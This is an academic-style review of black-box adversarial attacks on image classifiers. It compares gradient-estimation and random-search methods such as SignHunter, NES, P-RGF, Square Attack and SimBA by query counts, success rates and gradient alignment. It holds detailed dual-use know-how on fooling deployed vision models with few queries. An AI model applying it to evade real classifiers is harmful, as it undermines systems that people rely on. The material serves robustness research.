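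On ResNet-50, DPAttack's starting direction had the highest cosine with sign(g) of all the starts compared, and its mean l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078, against 0.363 for Gaussian noise. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, DPAttack's cosine also stayed above those of RayS and ADBA as the queries increased. On 200 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and an l-infinity limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% within 50 queries and ADBA on 22.5%. With 5,000 queries both reached 100%, with a median of 39 queries for DPAttack and 102 for ADBA.

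Swapping the parts of the attack separately gives a less uniform result. These are success rates within 500 queries on ImageNet:

| Starting vector | ViT, fixed blocks | ViT, runs of signs | Robust WideResNet-50, fixed blocks | Robust WideResNet-50, runs of signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| All +1 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Frequency-matched noise | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |

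With fixed blocks, the frequency-matched start did no better than a vector of +1s on ViT and much worse on the adversarially trained network. It did better only when the search kept its runs of signs together. The starting cosines come from ResNet-50, so the ranking may differ on these two models, but a better-aligned start seems to help little if the search breaks up its pattern.

Comparing search methods shows a closer link between alignment and success. Flipping runs of signs gave higher cosines than flipping fixed blocks from the same start. On ViT, the two methods had the same success rate at 100 queries, but flipping runs did better by 11 percentage points at 300 and by 2.5 at 5,000, when nearly every attack succeeded anyway.

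## How accurate must an estimate be for an attack to work?

An attack can work even when its gradient estimate is very inaccurate. One sign step can fool an ImageNet classifier on most images when about 60% of its signs are correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. An attack that takes many steps can succeed with estimates whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.014. The accuracy an attacker needs depends on the perturbation limit, the model and the number of steps.

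### Experiments that set the accuracy directly

Ilyas and colleagues computed the true gradient, kept its sign in a chosen share of the coordinates, and randomized the sign in the rest. They then used these signs to take one FGSM step with an l-infinity limit of 0.05. When they kept the correct sign in a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

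"20% correct" makes the step sound worse than it is. Half of the random signs are also right, by luck, so the expected sign agreement is

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

which is 60% for k = 0.2. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an attack can work without correct estimates for even most of the coordinates, but most of the signs in this step were in fact correct.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with l-infinity limits of 0.3, 12 (on a scale of 0 to 255) and 0.05. On each dataset, a step with the correct signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradient entries fooled the model on about 70% of the images. They counted only images the model had classified correctly before the step, which left 987, 962 and 792 out of 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues define their rate as the share of all 1,000 images misclassified after the step. If their sample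 included images the model already got wrong, the step caused only part of the 60%.

Random signs alone might also fool some images at a limit of 0.05, but probably few, since Liu and colleagues found that random sign vectors had to reach a size of 0.363 on average to change ResNet-50's label.

### Why so few correct signs are enough

A sign step gains about ε times the directional derivative along its signs, and the contributions of coordinates with random signs to that derivative roughly cancel. If the coordinates with correct signs are a random fraction k of the total, the expected derivative is k‖g‖₁, or k times its maximum. The random signs make the derivative vary by only about ‖g‖. This variation is hundreds of times smaller than ‖g‖₁ for an input the size of Inception-v3's, unless a few coordinates dominate the gradient.

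Suppose the loss is the logarithmic margin and every gradient entry has magnitude 0.001. Moving one pixel value by 0.05 in the right direction raises the loss by 0.00005, so 268,203 such moves raise it by 13.4. With k = 0.2, the loss rises by 2.7, give or take 0.03. This increase is enough to change the label on any image where the correct class is up to about 14 times as probable as the next most probable class.

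In general, let M be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label flips. To first order, the step succeeds if

k > M / (ε‖g‖₁)

If a perfect step would gain five times as much as the attack needs, then 20% of the signs is enough. Only the product kε matters here, so 20% of the signs at a limit of 0.05 should gain as much as a perfect step at 0.01. The result of Ilyas and colleagues is then equivalent to a perfect step of 0.01 fooling most of their images, which is less surprising.

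Choosing the largest entries gives the same sign agreement as choosing at random but a larger gain. If the gradient's entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest 30% of them make up 58% of ‖g‖₁. The step then achieves 58% of the maximum gain, compared with 30% for a random choice, although both steps have 65% of their signs right.

A black-box attacker needs many queries to reach this accuracy. If the gradient entries are Gaussian, a sign step along an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is c achieves a fraction c of the maximum gain. Matching the 20% experiment therefore takes a cosine of 0.2, or about 11,000 random probes on Inception-v3. Only about 56% of the signs would be right, but they would tend to be the signs of the larger entries. Attacks on this model usually succeed with far fewer queries by taking many steps.

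### What the limit and the model change

A smaller limit on the perturbation raises the share of signs that must be correct. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly switched to l2 limits of 3 on MNIST and 127 on CIFAR-10, the same experiment fooled the classifier on far fewer images. On CIFAR-10, a sign vector within the l2 limit moves each pixel value by 2.3 instead of 12, and the step failed on 32% of the images even with every sign correct.

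For ImageNet the l2 limit was 5, which allows a change of 0.0097 per value instead of 0.05. The step shrinks by the same factor as on CIFAR-10, but Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly mention a significant drop only for the other two datasets. This may be because, by the formula, a step of 0.0097 with every sign correct should gain about as much as the 20% experiment did, which was enough for most images.

An attacker can do better than even perfect signs at the starting point. SignHunter failed on only 21% of the CIFAR-10 images within the same l2 limit, with a mean of 692 queries. It keeps a sign change if the loss rises over the whole step, so it responds to curvature that the gradient at the original image doesn't describe.

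Adversarial training makes the loss less sensitive to small changes, and it can leave images on which even exact gradients fail. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked two adversarially trained networks from public challenges, using 10,000 test images for each and results as of February 2019:

| Network and l-infinity limit | Accuracy after PGD with exact gradients | Accuracy after SignHunter, 5,000 queries |
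|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.71% | 91.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 45.71% | 47.16% |

PGD used 5,000 gradients per image on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. A more accurate gradient estimate would not have helped PGD on the MNIST images that survived the attack, although the same number of gradients had been more than enough against an ordinary network.

Some forms of adversarial training offer much less protection. A version of Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from other models misclassified 26.73% of clean ImageNet images. After 1,000 SignHunter queries per image, with a perturbation limit of 0.0625, it misclassified 90.75%.

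### What one inaccurate step can gain

Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the attacker moves a distance η along a unit vector v, the loss then satisfies

f(x + ηv) ≥ f(x) + η(g · v) − (L/2)η²

The last term allows for the worst curvature that L permits. The right-hand side is largest at η = (g · v)/L. Writing c for the cosine between v and g, the guaranteed gain there is

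(g · v)² / (2L) = c²‖g‖² / (2L)

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) uses this inequality to relate the quality of an estimate to the speed of an attack. Doubling the cosine quadruples the guaranteed gain, because the loss rises twice as fast along v and the attacker can safely step twice as far. Any positive cosine allows some progress, but the step must be short if the estimate is poor. A step more than twice the best length is no longer guaranteed to increase the loss.

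With q orthogonal random probes, the mean squared cosine is q/D, so the expected guaranteed gain per probe is ‖g‖²/(2LD), whatever q is. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that, for smooth convex losses, the bound on total queries doesn't depend on q either. *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026) cites a similar result, in which m probes per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of m as long as m is below D. An attacker who can send queries in parallel may therefore prefer large batches, which take less time even if they don't reduce the number of queries. Attack losses are not convex, so these results are only a guide.

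Lin and colleagues prove that when an attack averages independent probes, using one probe per step makes the best use of a fixed budget, because the gain per probe is proportional to 1/(D + q + 1). Here D is the input dimension and q is the number of probes per step. Using 50 probes per step instead of one reduces this gain by only 0.02% on Inception-v3, while using 1,000 reduces it by about 25% on CIFAR-10.

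If least squares removes the overlap between probes, the bound for convex losses depends only on the total number of probes. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere, the bound is best with D probes per step, where D is the number of inputs. With 268,203 inputs and 10,000 queries, an attacker can't complete even one such step.

Larger batches can affect other optimisers differently. *Why Does Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization Work?* (2026) analyses two algorithms, and larger batches reduce the query count of only one of them, up to a limit.

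### Many poor steps or one good one

Whether an attacker should divide 10,000 probes among many steps can be worked out exactly if the gradient never changes. Assume that it doesn't, and that the attacker takes T steps of length one, each along a fresh estimate from q independent probes. Let d₁, …, d_T be the steps and S their sum. Each step has an expected cosine of c with g, where c² is about q/(D + q − 1). The errors of different steps are unrelated, so the inner product of two steps averages c². This gives

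g · E[S] = Tc‖g‖

E‖S‖² = T + T(T − 1)c²

squared alignment of S = Tc² / (1 + (T − 1)c²) = Tq / (Tq + D − 1)

The last expression is the formula for a single estimate from all Tq probes. Adding up T averages of q probes each is the same as adding up all Tq probes, apart from the scaling of each step.

On Inception-v3, when an attack takes 200 steps with 50 probes each, every step has a cosine of 0.014 with g, and the sum of the steps has a cosine of 0.19. A single step estimated from 10,000 probes, the same total, also has a cosine of 0.19 with g. The two attacks end up equally well aligned with g, although the cosines of their individual estimates differ by a factor of 14.

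The 200 steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so they end only 14.4 units from the start, having moved 2.7 units along g. Steps of ε/200 would therefore use only 7% of the perturbation limit, so the attacker needs steps of about ε/14 to use all of it.

Cheng and colleagues (the 2019 paper on transfer-based priors) ran an attack of this kind on Inception-v3, with 50 random probes per step, an l2 step length of 2 and an l2 limit of 16.4. Without any prior, it succeeded on 97.7% of the images within 10,000 queries, and the successful attacks took 1,309 queries on average, or about 26 steps. If the gradient had stayed constant, the perturbation after 26 steps would have had a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.07 with g, so the image would have moved only 0.7 along g. A single step of 0.7 exactly along g would have raised the loss as much, and that is less than a twentieth of the limit.

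The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many more probes an attack needs when a model is more robust. An attacker who uses the whole perturbation limit of 16.4 needs a final cosine of 0.043 to move 0.7 units along g, which takes about 490 probes. If the model were ten times less sensitive, the image would have to move 7 units, which would require a cosine of 0.43 and about 60,000 probes. Halving the perturbation limit also doubles the required cosine, which roughly quadruples the number of probes as long as the cosine is small.

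### What a per-step cosine can rank

A higher cosine per step means a better estimator if the two attacks being compared use the same number of queries per estimate and the same step length, and draw fresh probes each time. Otherwise the comparison can be badly misleading. The table divides 10,000 queries on Inception-v3 in different ways, using one-sided differences and still assuming a constant gradient:

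| Probes per step | Steps | Cosine of each step | Cosine of the total perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.0019 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.0039 | 0.170 |
| 50 | 196 | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| 999 | 10 | 0.061 | 0.190 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

The cosine per step varies by a factor of about 100, but the final cosine varies by only a factor of 1.4. The variation in the final cosine comes almost entirely from the query at x, which every step requires. With one probe per step, these queries use half of the budget. A fairer measure for fresh estimates is the squared cosine divided by the number of queries, which is about 3.7 millionths with 50 probes and 3.6 millionths with 9,999.

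Lin and colleagues count probes but not the query at x. Including that query in their formula for averaged probes raises the best q from one to about √D, which is 518 for Inception-v3 and 55 for CIFAR-10. A smaller q can do almost as well. On Inception-v3, 50 probes per step come within 2% of the best gain per query. Paired differences don't need the query at x, so one pair per step is still best for them.

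Reusing old probes also complicates the comparison, because an estimator that carries its last estimate forward has a higher cosine at each step, but its successive steps share errors. If the gradient is constant, the final direction can't contain more information than all the probes together provide. The steps point in more similar directions, though, so the attack moves further, as it would with longer steps.

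An experiment by Cheng, Wu and Zhu fits this account. They ran targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images with 20 probes per step and recorded the median number of queries:

| Learning rate | Fresh estimates | Previous estimate reused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 777 | 484 |
| 0.1 | 1,596 | 572 |
| 0.05 | not reported | 704 |

When each step used a fresh estimate, halving the learning rate doubled the number of queries the attack needed, even with the same estimator. Reusing the previous estimate offset most of this increase. The paper's theory predicts this, because the gradient changes less over a shorter step, so the previous estimate stays more accurate. A high cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient can therefore mean that the attack is moving slowly.

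### Where the calculation breaks down

The gradient does change during an attack. If successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9, as in the NES attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, and each change is unrelated to the last, the cosine between the first gradient and the current one falls to about 0.12 after 20 steps. An estimate made at the start is nearly useless by then. The actual decline is probably slower, because some correlation remained even after much longer steps. But a changing gradient still favours dividing the queries among several estimates, because an attacker who uses them all on one estimate can't correct the direction later. In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's l2 attacks on MNIST, SignHunter's results improved abruptly each time it moved the image and began a new estimate there.

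With sign steps, by contrast, combining all the probes into one estimate can work better than taking many small steps. If the attacker takes the signs of each estimate from a few probes, every step casts one vote per coordinate, and a barely positive entry counts as much as a large one. Suppose that the gradient is constant with Gaussian entries, and that the attacker clips the perturbation to the l-infinity limit only at the end. Many sign steps can then achieve at most about 80% of the gain of one sign step based on all the probes. PGD can lose more because it clips after every step. Once a pixel value has reached the limit, further votes in the same direction have no effect, but a single vote in the opposite direction moves it back.

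Projection has a milder effect under an l2 limit. With the step length and limit that Cheng and colleagues used in 2019, the perturbation would reach the limit after about 66 steps, or 3,400 queries. After that, projection shrinks the contribution of all earlier steps whenever the attacker adds a new one. With a constant gradient, the cosine after 10,000 queries would be about 0.18, compared with 0.19 without projection, and it would eventually level off at about 0.21. With shorter steps, it would level off at a higher value but take longer to get there.

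Few experiments vary the number of probes per step while holding the total query count fixed. In the closest one, Tu and colleagues plotted the distortion of AutoZOOM's ImageNet examples against the number of queries for several numbers of probes per step. Using more than one probe led to a lower final distortion than using one, but using more than four brought little further improvement. This comparison covers only the phase after the label has flipped, when noisy steps may keep the attack from settling close to the original image. Before the flip, AutoZOOM uses one probe per step, and its version with a trained image decoder still succeeded on all 50 images, with a mean of 13,525 queries to the first success.

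## Do methods with better-aligned estimates succeed more often?

Methods with better-aligned estimates do not reliably succeed more often. When two attacks differ mainly in their gradient estimates, the better-aligned one tends to need fewer queries, but its success rate may hardly change. Alignment predicts success poorly when the attacks have different designs. On MNIST, one attack fooled more images than white-box FGSM, even though the cosine between their directions was only 0.2 to 0.3.

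### Success rates near the ceiling

Cheng and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison when they ran P-RGF against the plain random gradient-free method (RGF). Both attacks used PGD with the same step length, the same l2 limit and 50 probes per estimate. P-RGF tilted its probes towards a surrogate's gradient, and on Inception-v3 this gave it a higher cosine with the true gradient. Each cell below gives the success rate within 10,000 queries, then the mean number of queries over successful attacks:

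| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| P-RGF, fixed weight 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| P-RGF, fixed weight 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| P-RGF, best weight | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Bandit method with tiles | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |

With the best weight, P-RGF needed 43% fewer queries than RGF on Inception-v3, but its success rate was only 0.4 percentage points higher. On VGG-16, it used less than half as many queries as RGF, but its success rate was slightly lower.

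The success rate only records whether an attack finished within the query limit, so an attack that took 9,000 queries counts the same as one that took 90. RGF succeeded on 97.7% of the images, which left at most 2.3 percentage points for a better estimator to gain. A lower limit would have shown a larger difference between the two methods. If the number of queries needed by successful attacks followed an exponential distribution with the means in the table, a limit of 1,000 queries would give success rates of about 52% for RGF and 72% for P-RGF.

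Some of the saving comes from skipping probes rather than from better alignment. When the surrogate's cosine is above about 0.019, P-RGF follows the surrogate and skips the probes. With a fixed weight of 0.05, it never skips them, but it still needed 22% fewer queries than RGF, or about 20 steps instead of 26. The further drop to 745 queries comes from both better-chosen weights and skipped probes.

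The results with a weight of 0.5 show how an average can mislead. On Inception-v3, this weight lowered both the mean number of queries and the success rate. The formula for P-RGF suggests that this happened because the estimate almost copies the surrogate's gradient. When the surrogate's cosine is 0.02, the estimate's is also 0.02, compared with 0.014 for RGF, but when the surrogate's falls to 0.005, the estimate's falls to about 0.006. The surrogate's cosine fell as the attacks went on, so the surrogate probably helped on easy images but gave worse directions than random probes would have on hard ones.

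On VGG-16, the bandit method has the lowest mean query count, but it failed on 5.1% of the images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, its mean rises to about 774, almost the same as RGF's 768, while P-RGF's is 370.

### How SignHunter finds signs

SignHunter, the attack of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, estimates only the signs of the gradient's entries, not their sizes. It starts with a vector of signs and measures the loss after moving every coordinate by the full perturbation limit in the direction of its sign. It then flips all the signs, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on down to single coordinates. It keeps a flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far and undoes it otherwise.

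Take a linear loss with gradient g = (3, −1, −2, 1) and a starting vector of four plus signs. The loss then rises in proportion to s · g, where s is the sign vector:

| Flip tried | Signs | s · g | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | + + + + | 1 | |
| all | − − − − | −1 | no |
| first half | − − + + | −3 | no |
| second half | + + − − | 3 | yes |
| first coordinate | − + − − | −3 | no |
| second coordinate | + − − − | 5 | yes |
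| third coordinate | + − + − | 1 | no |
| fourth coordinate | + − − + | 7 | yes |

Flipping the second half corrected the third sign but made the fourth wrong, so sign agreement stayed at two out of four while the directional derivative tripled. The search ends with every sign correct, which is the FGSM direction. SignHunter keeps any flip that raises the loss, and any improvement in sign agreement is a by-product.

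A full SignHunter search of D coordinates takes roughly 2D queries, twice as many as testing each coordinate once, so its benefit comes from stopping early. On Inception-v3, 10,000 queries are enough to test every block of 66 pixel values and about a fifth of the blocks of 33, so SignHunter never tests a single value on its own.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared it with NES, the bandit method with tiles, and ZO-SignSGD, which moves along the signs of a random-direction estimate. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with a limit of 10,000 queries. The cells again give success rates and mean queries over successful attacks:

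| Dataset and norm | SignHunter | NES | ZO-SignSGD | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 100%, 11 | 37%, 235 | 37%, 157 | 32%, 328 |
| MNIST, l2 | 96%, 1,064 | 37%, 361 | 25%, 881 | 41%, 673 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 93%, 121 | 63%, 313 | 63%, 161 | 5%, 432 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 79%, 692 | 33%, 497 | 20%, 528 | 61%, 1,202 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 98%, 579 | 74%, 1,536 | 77%, 1,055 | 93%, 1,010 |
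| ImageNet, l2 | 77%, 1,986 | 58%, 1,394 | 48%, 931 | 89%, 1,636 |

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also plotted the average loss, sign agreement, cosine and success rate against the number of queries. Both SignHunter and the bandit method improved their sign agreement and cosine as the attacks went on. SignHunter generally improved faster, especially in sign agreement, and they give the l2 attacks on ImageNet as the clearest example. But that is the only row of the table where SignHunter was beaten, with a success rate of 77% against the bandit method's 89%. Sign agreement ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries, which matter for an l2 step. Under the l-infinity norm, SignHunter had the highest success rate on all three datasets.

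Even there, the alignment plots are hard to compare because, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note, each estimate stops changing once its attack succeeds. On MNIST under the l-infinity norm, SignHunter succeeded after 11 queries on average. By then it had tested no block smaller than about 98 pixels. If the gradient's entries were independent and Gaussian, even the best signs for eight such blocks would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with the gradient.

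An attack's estimates can therefore look poorly aligned because the attack succeeds quickly. Suppose two attacks use the same estimator, whose cosine grows by 0.01 with every 100 queries. One takes long steps and succeeds after 100 queries, and the other takes short steps and succeeds after 900. At 1,000 queries, the plot shows a cosine of 0.01 for the faster attack and 0.09 for the slower one.

### A learned estimate against a measured one

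Cosines are available as printed numbers, rather than plots, for two attacks on the same network. In *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the gradient of a classifier's loss from an image. They trained it on the gradients of several other classifiers so that it could adapt to a new one from a few measurements. In every third step of an attack on tiny-ImageNet (photographs of 64 by 64 pixels), they used symmetric differences to measure the target's gradient at the 500 coordinates where the last predicted gradient was largest, then adjusted their network using these measurements. In the other steps they followed the network's prediction, which takes no gradient queries.

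They compared this "meta attack" with ZOO, which measures coordinates throughout. The target was a ResNet-34:

| Attack | Cosine with true gradient | Success rate | Mean l2 distortion | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta attack, untargeted | 0.356 | 99% | 0.53 | 3,268 |
| ZOO, untargeted | 0.395 | 100% | 0.47 | 25,344 |
| Meta attack, targeted | 0.225 | 54% | 1.21 | 12,897 |
| ZOO, targeted | 0.363 | 60% | 1.03 | 88,966 |

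In both settings, ZOO has the higher cosine and the higher success rate. The success rates differ much less than the query counts, with the meta attack using about 86% fewer queries than ZOO. Du and colleagues list these counts next to the cosines, but they are mean totals for whole attacks rather than counts for single estimates, so readers can't use them to calculate how much cosine each method gets per query.

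The untargeted success rates may also overstate how well both methods work. Du and colleagues define success as the share of 1,000 randomly selected images that the model misclassifies, and this ResNet-34 classifies only 69.7% of clean images correctly. Unless they first removed the images the model already misclassified, about 300 of the 1,000 counted as successes before either attack began.

A second experiment changed only the gradient predictor. In untargeted attacks on MNIST, the trained network reached 100% success with a mean of 1,103 queries, compared with 91.2% and 1,721 queries for the same network with random starting weights. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to less accurate gradients early in the attack, which is plausible, but they report no cosine similarities for these runs.

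### Cases where worse alignment wins

In the same tiny-ImageNet experiments, AutoZOOM's targeted attacks on ResNet-34 succeeded on 95% of the images with a mean of 52,174 queries, a higher success rate and fewer queries than ZOO. By default, AutoZOOM uses one random probe per estimate until the label flips. If Du and colleagues kept that default, AutoZOOM did far better than ZOO with much less accurate estimates, since a single probe's typical cosine is below ZOO's 0.363 in any search space with eight or more dimensions.

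The Gaussian random field attack of Sahu and colleagues can be compared directly with white-box FGSM, because both take a single sign step of full length, though the attack uses an estimated gradient. On MNIST, the attack overtook FGSM at about 75 queries, and its lead grew as the budget rose to 200. Over roughly the same range, the cosine between its direction and FGSM's fell from about 0.3 to about 0.2. The attack therefore succeeded more often as its alignment fell, and it outperformed FGSM, whose cosine with its own direction is 1 by definition.

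Curvature is a likelier explanation for the attack's lead over FGSM than the one Sahu and colleagues give, which is that their model of the gradient uses information from other images. That information would help to estimate the true gradient, but FGSM already has the true gradient. The attack measured the loss at some distance from the image, with a probe setting of 0.15 on MNIST, and differences over such distances can be a better guide to a step of up to 0.3 than the slope at the starting point. The choice of smooth directions must matter too, because a version of the attack without correlations between pixels did worse than FGSM at every budget.

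On ImageNet, where its cosine was also poor, the random field attack beat two gradient-estimating rivals on all three networks, with at most 1,000 queries per image and an l-infinity limit of 0.05:

| Network | Random field attack | Bandit method | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-bn | 95.2% | 85.8% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.0% | 77.5% | 55.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 75.0% | 68.4% | 45.0% |

This doesn't show that poor alignment beat good alignment, because the cosines that Sahu and colleagues discuss compare their attack with FGSM, not with these rivals. With 100 probes per step, the formula gives NES a cosine of at most 0.026 on VGG16-bn. Sahu and colleagues' attack could easily have had the highest cosine of the three, even though its cosine was far below 1.

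A recent example comes from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the queries made so far. The model predicts the loss at every point, with an uncertainty, and therefore also predicts the gradient. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) alternates between making a few queries, chosen to most reduce the model's uncertainty about the gradient, and moving the image. An older method, GIBO, also reduces this uncertainty first, then moves the image along the model's average prediction of the gradient. If the model is right, that direction has the highest expected inner product with the true gradient.

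GRAPE instead picks the direction with the largest expected progress, counting only the cases in which there is progress. Suppose the predicted rate of progress is 1, give or take 0.1, in one direction and 0, give or take 2, in another. GIBO's rule favours the first. GRAPE favours the second, scoring it at 1.6 and the first at 1.0, because it ignores the half of the cases in which the second direction loses ground. Yet GRAPE needed a mean of 216 queries for a successful attack on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10, while GIBO needed 981 and 1,613.

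The two methods query different points, so their models may not be equally accurate, and the more successful method's directions may not have been less well aligned. Suwandi and Yin judge the attacks by queries to the first success and by success rate, neither of which compares an estimate with a backpropagated gradient. The uncertainty that GRAPE reduces doesn't measure alignment either, because a model with wrong assumptions can assign low uncertainty to a wrong direction.

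### What else differs between the attacks

Step size is the most obvious confounder. In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's ImageNet l-infinity experiments, every SignHunter query also tested a candidate adversarial example, while NES moved the image by only 0.02 after each batch of finite differences. On an easy image, SignHunter could have finished before NES took its first step, regardless of how good either estimate was.

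Tuning also affects success rates, except for SignHunter, which has nothing to tune. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the published settings of the rival attacks worked poorly in their setup, so they retuned them on an artificial loss with 25 images per dataset and 1,000 queries per image. The bandit method did best of the rivals on that loss but then succeeded on only 5% of the CIFAR-10 images under the l-infinity norm, compared with 63% for NES. A gap that large probably reflects the settings more than the estimates.

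Cosines from different papers may also differ because the papers used different losses and numbers of probes per step. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used the cross-entropy loss, while Du and colleagues' network predicts the gradient of a logarithmic margin. Also, a cosine averaged over all images and steps mostly reflects typical images, but when the success rate is close to 100%, it depends on the few hardest ones.

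NES and ZO-SignSGD are more alike than the other attacks in the SignHunter comparison. For the l2 attacks on ImageNet, both used 50 finite differences per step and the same probe size. NES took steps of length 2. ZO-SignSGD had a step size of 0.004, which gives steps of length about 2.07 if it applies to each coordinate. The main remaining difference is that ZO-SignSGD keeps only the signs of its estimate, which multiplies a small cosine with the gradient by about 0.8 if the entries are roughly Gaussian. The NES estimate should therefore be better aligned, and NES succeeded on 58% of the images, compared with 48% for ZO-SignSGD. Both rates are far from the 100% ceiling.

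### Predicting the outcome for a single image

These results all compare averages over images, so they don't show whether alignment can predict which images an attack will succeed on. For the basic methods, there is reason to doubt that it can. With random probes and no prior, the expected cosine depends only on the number of probes and the number of input dimensions, not on the image. With 50 probes on Inception-v3, it is about 0.0136, and the average over 26 steps would typically vary by only 0.0003 between images. That is too little variation to explain why some attacks succeed and others fail.

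Images differ in their margin, which is how much the loss must rise for the attack to succeed, and in the length of their gradient g. A step of length η whose direction has cosine c with the gradient raises the loss by about ηc‖g‖. Suppose two images are attacked with steps of length 2, a cosine of 0.014 and 51 queries per step. The first has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, so it takes about 18 steps, or 918 queries. The second has a margin of 1.5 and a gradient of length 1, so it takes about 54 steps, or 2,754 queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the attack succeeds on the first image and fails on the second, although the alignment is the same.

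A useful test would therefore check whether adding alignment to these simpler predictors improves predictions of success. A researcher could run one attack, with a prior so that the cosine varies between images, and pause it after, say, 300 queries. For each unsolved image, the researcher would record the cosine with the backpropagated gradient, the remaining margin and the gradient's length. For an l-infinity attack, the directional derivative along the estimate's signs would replace the cosine. After the attack had continued to its limit, the researcher would fit one prediction rule with alignment and one without it, and compare them on new images. Measuring before the outcome also avoids the problem of frozen estimates.

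The query limit should be low enough that only about half of the attacks succeed. At a success rate of 98%, a thousand images yield only 20 failures. Recording how many queries each successful attack took, and treating each failure as "more than the limit", would give more information than recording only success or failure.

Even a strong correlation could arise because easy images happen to have gradients that are easy to estimate. To rule this out, the researcher would have to set the alignment directly, as the experiments with randomised signs did for a single FGSM step. At each step of a longer attack, the direction could be

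v = c · g/‖g‖ + √(1 − c²) · r

where r is a random unit vector perpendicular to g. This has a cosine of exactly c with the true gradient. Running the attack on the same images with several values of c, while keeping the loss, step length and number of steps fixed, would show how success depends on alignment alone. The researcher could then compare a real attack with an artificial one that has the same cosine at each step. If the real attack succeeds more often, its errors must be less harmful than random ones, perhaps because they follow the curvature of the loss. If it succeeds less often, one possible cause is that it repeats the same errors from step to step, which the researcher could check by reusing part of r at the next step.

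## Why can attacks that estimate no gradient do as well?

An attacker doesn't need to know the gradient if trial and error finds a change that works. Random search proposes a change to the image, queries the model on the result, and keeps the change if the loss has risen. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, found that such attacks tend to do better than those that estimate gradients under a fixed perturbation limit, especially in the l-infinity norm. It found gradient estimation better for making the perturbation as small as possible. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern.

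### Two searches that use scores

SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), changes an image along perpendicular directions of length one. Each direction is either a single pixel value or a wave pattern from the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The attack picks an untried direction at random, adds a fixed multiple of it to the image and queries the model. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, it moves on to another direction. Because the directions are perpendicular, k accepted steps of size s give a perturbation of l2 length s√k, so an l2 limit of 5 allows 625 accepted steps of size 0.2.

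Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, measured 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction. A linear loss would give 1.5, since half the directions would succeed on the first query and the other half would need a second.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) changes one square of pixels at a time, at a random position. Under the l-infinity norm, it moves all the square's values within each colour channel together to the upper or lower limit, which keeps the image near the boundary of the allowed changes. It uses one query to determine whether to keep each change. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so early changes are coarse and later ones are fine.

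Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, on ImageNet networks, their untargeted l-infinity attack was 1.8 to 3 times as query-efficient as SignHunter, which also tests changes at the full perturbation limit.

### Square Attack, SimBA and the bandit method in 2026

Tariolle and Yger ran both searches and the bandit method of Ilyas and colleagues on 100 ImageNet images per network, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. These are the untargeted success rates:

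| Network | Square Attack | SimBA | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 85% | 37% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 84% | 49% |
| ResNet-50 | 81% | 43% | 25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 46% | 28% |

The two searches ran for up to 10,000 iterations and the bandit method for up to 5,000, but this probably isn't why the bandit method did badly. Its mean over all runs was 3,254 iterations with each failure counted as 5,000, which works out at about 306 per successful attack. It succeeded early or not at all, so a longer run would probably have added little. Square Attack's mean of 1,076, with failures counted as 10,000, implies that it had succeeded on at least 82% of the images by iteration 5,000.

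An iteration can also take more than one query. Tariolle and Yger count one query per bandit iteration, but the method Ilyas and colleagues published makes two. If their version does too, it had 10,000 queries, the same as Square Attack. SimBA had more than either, at about 14,000 to 15,000.

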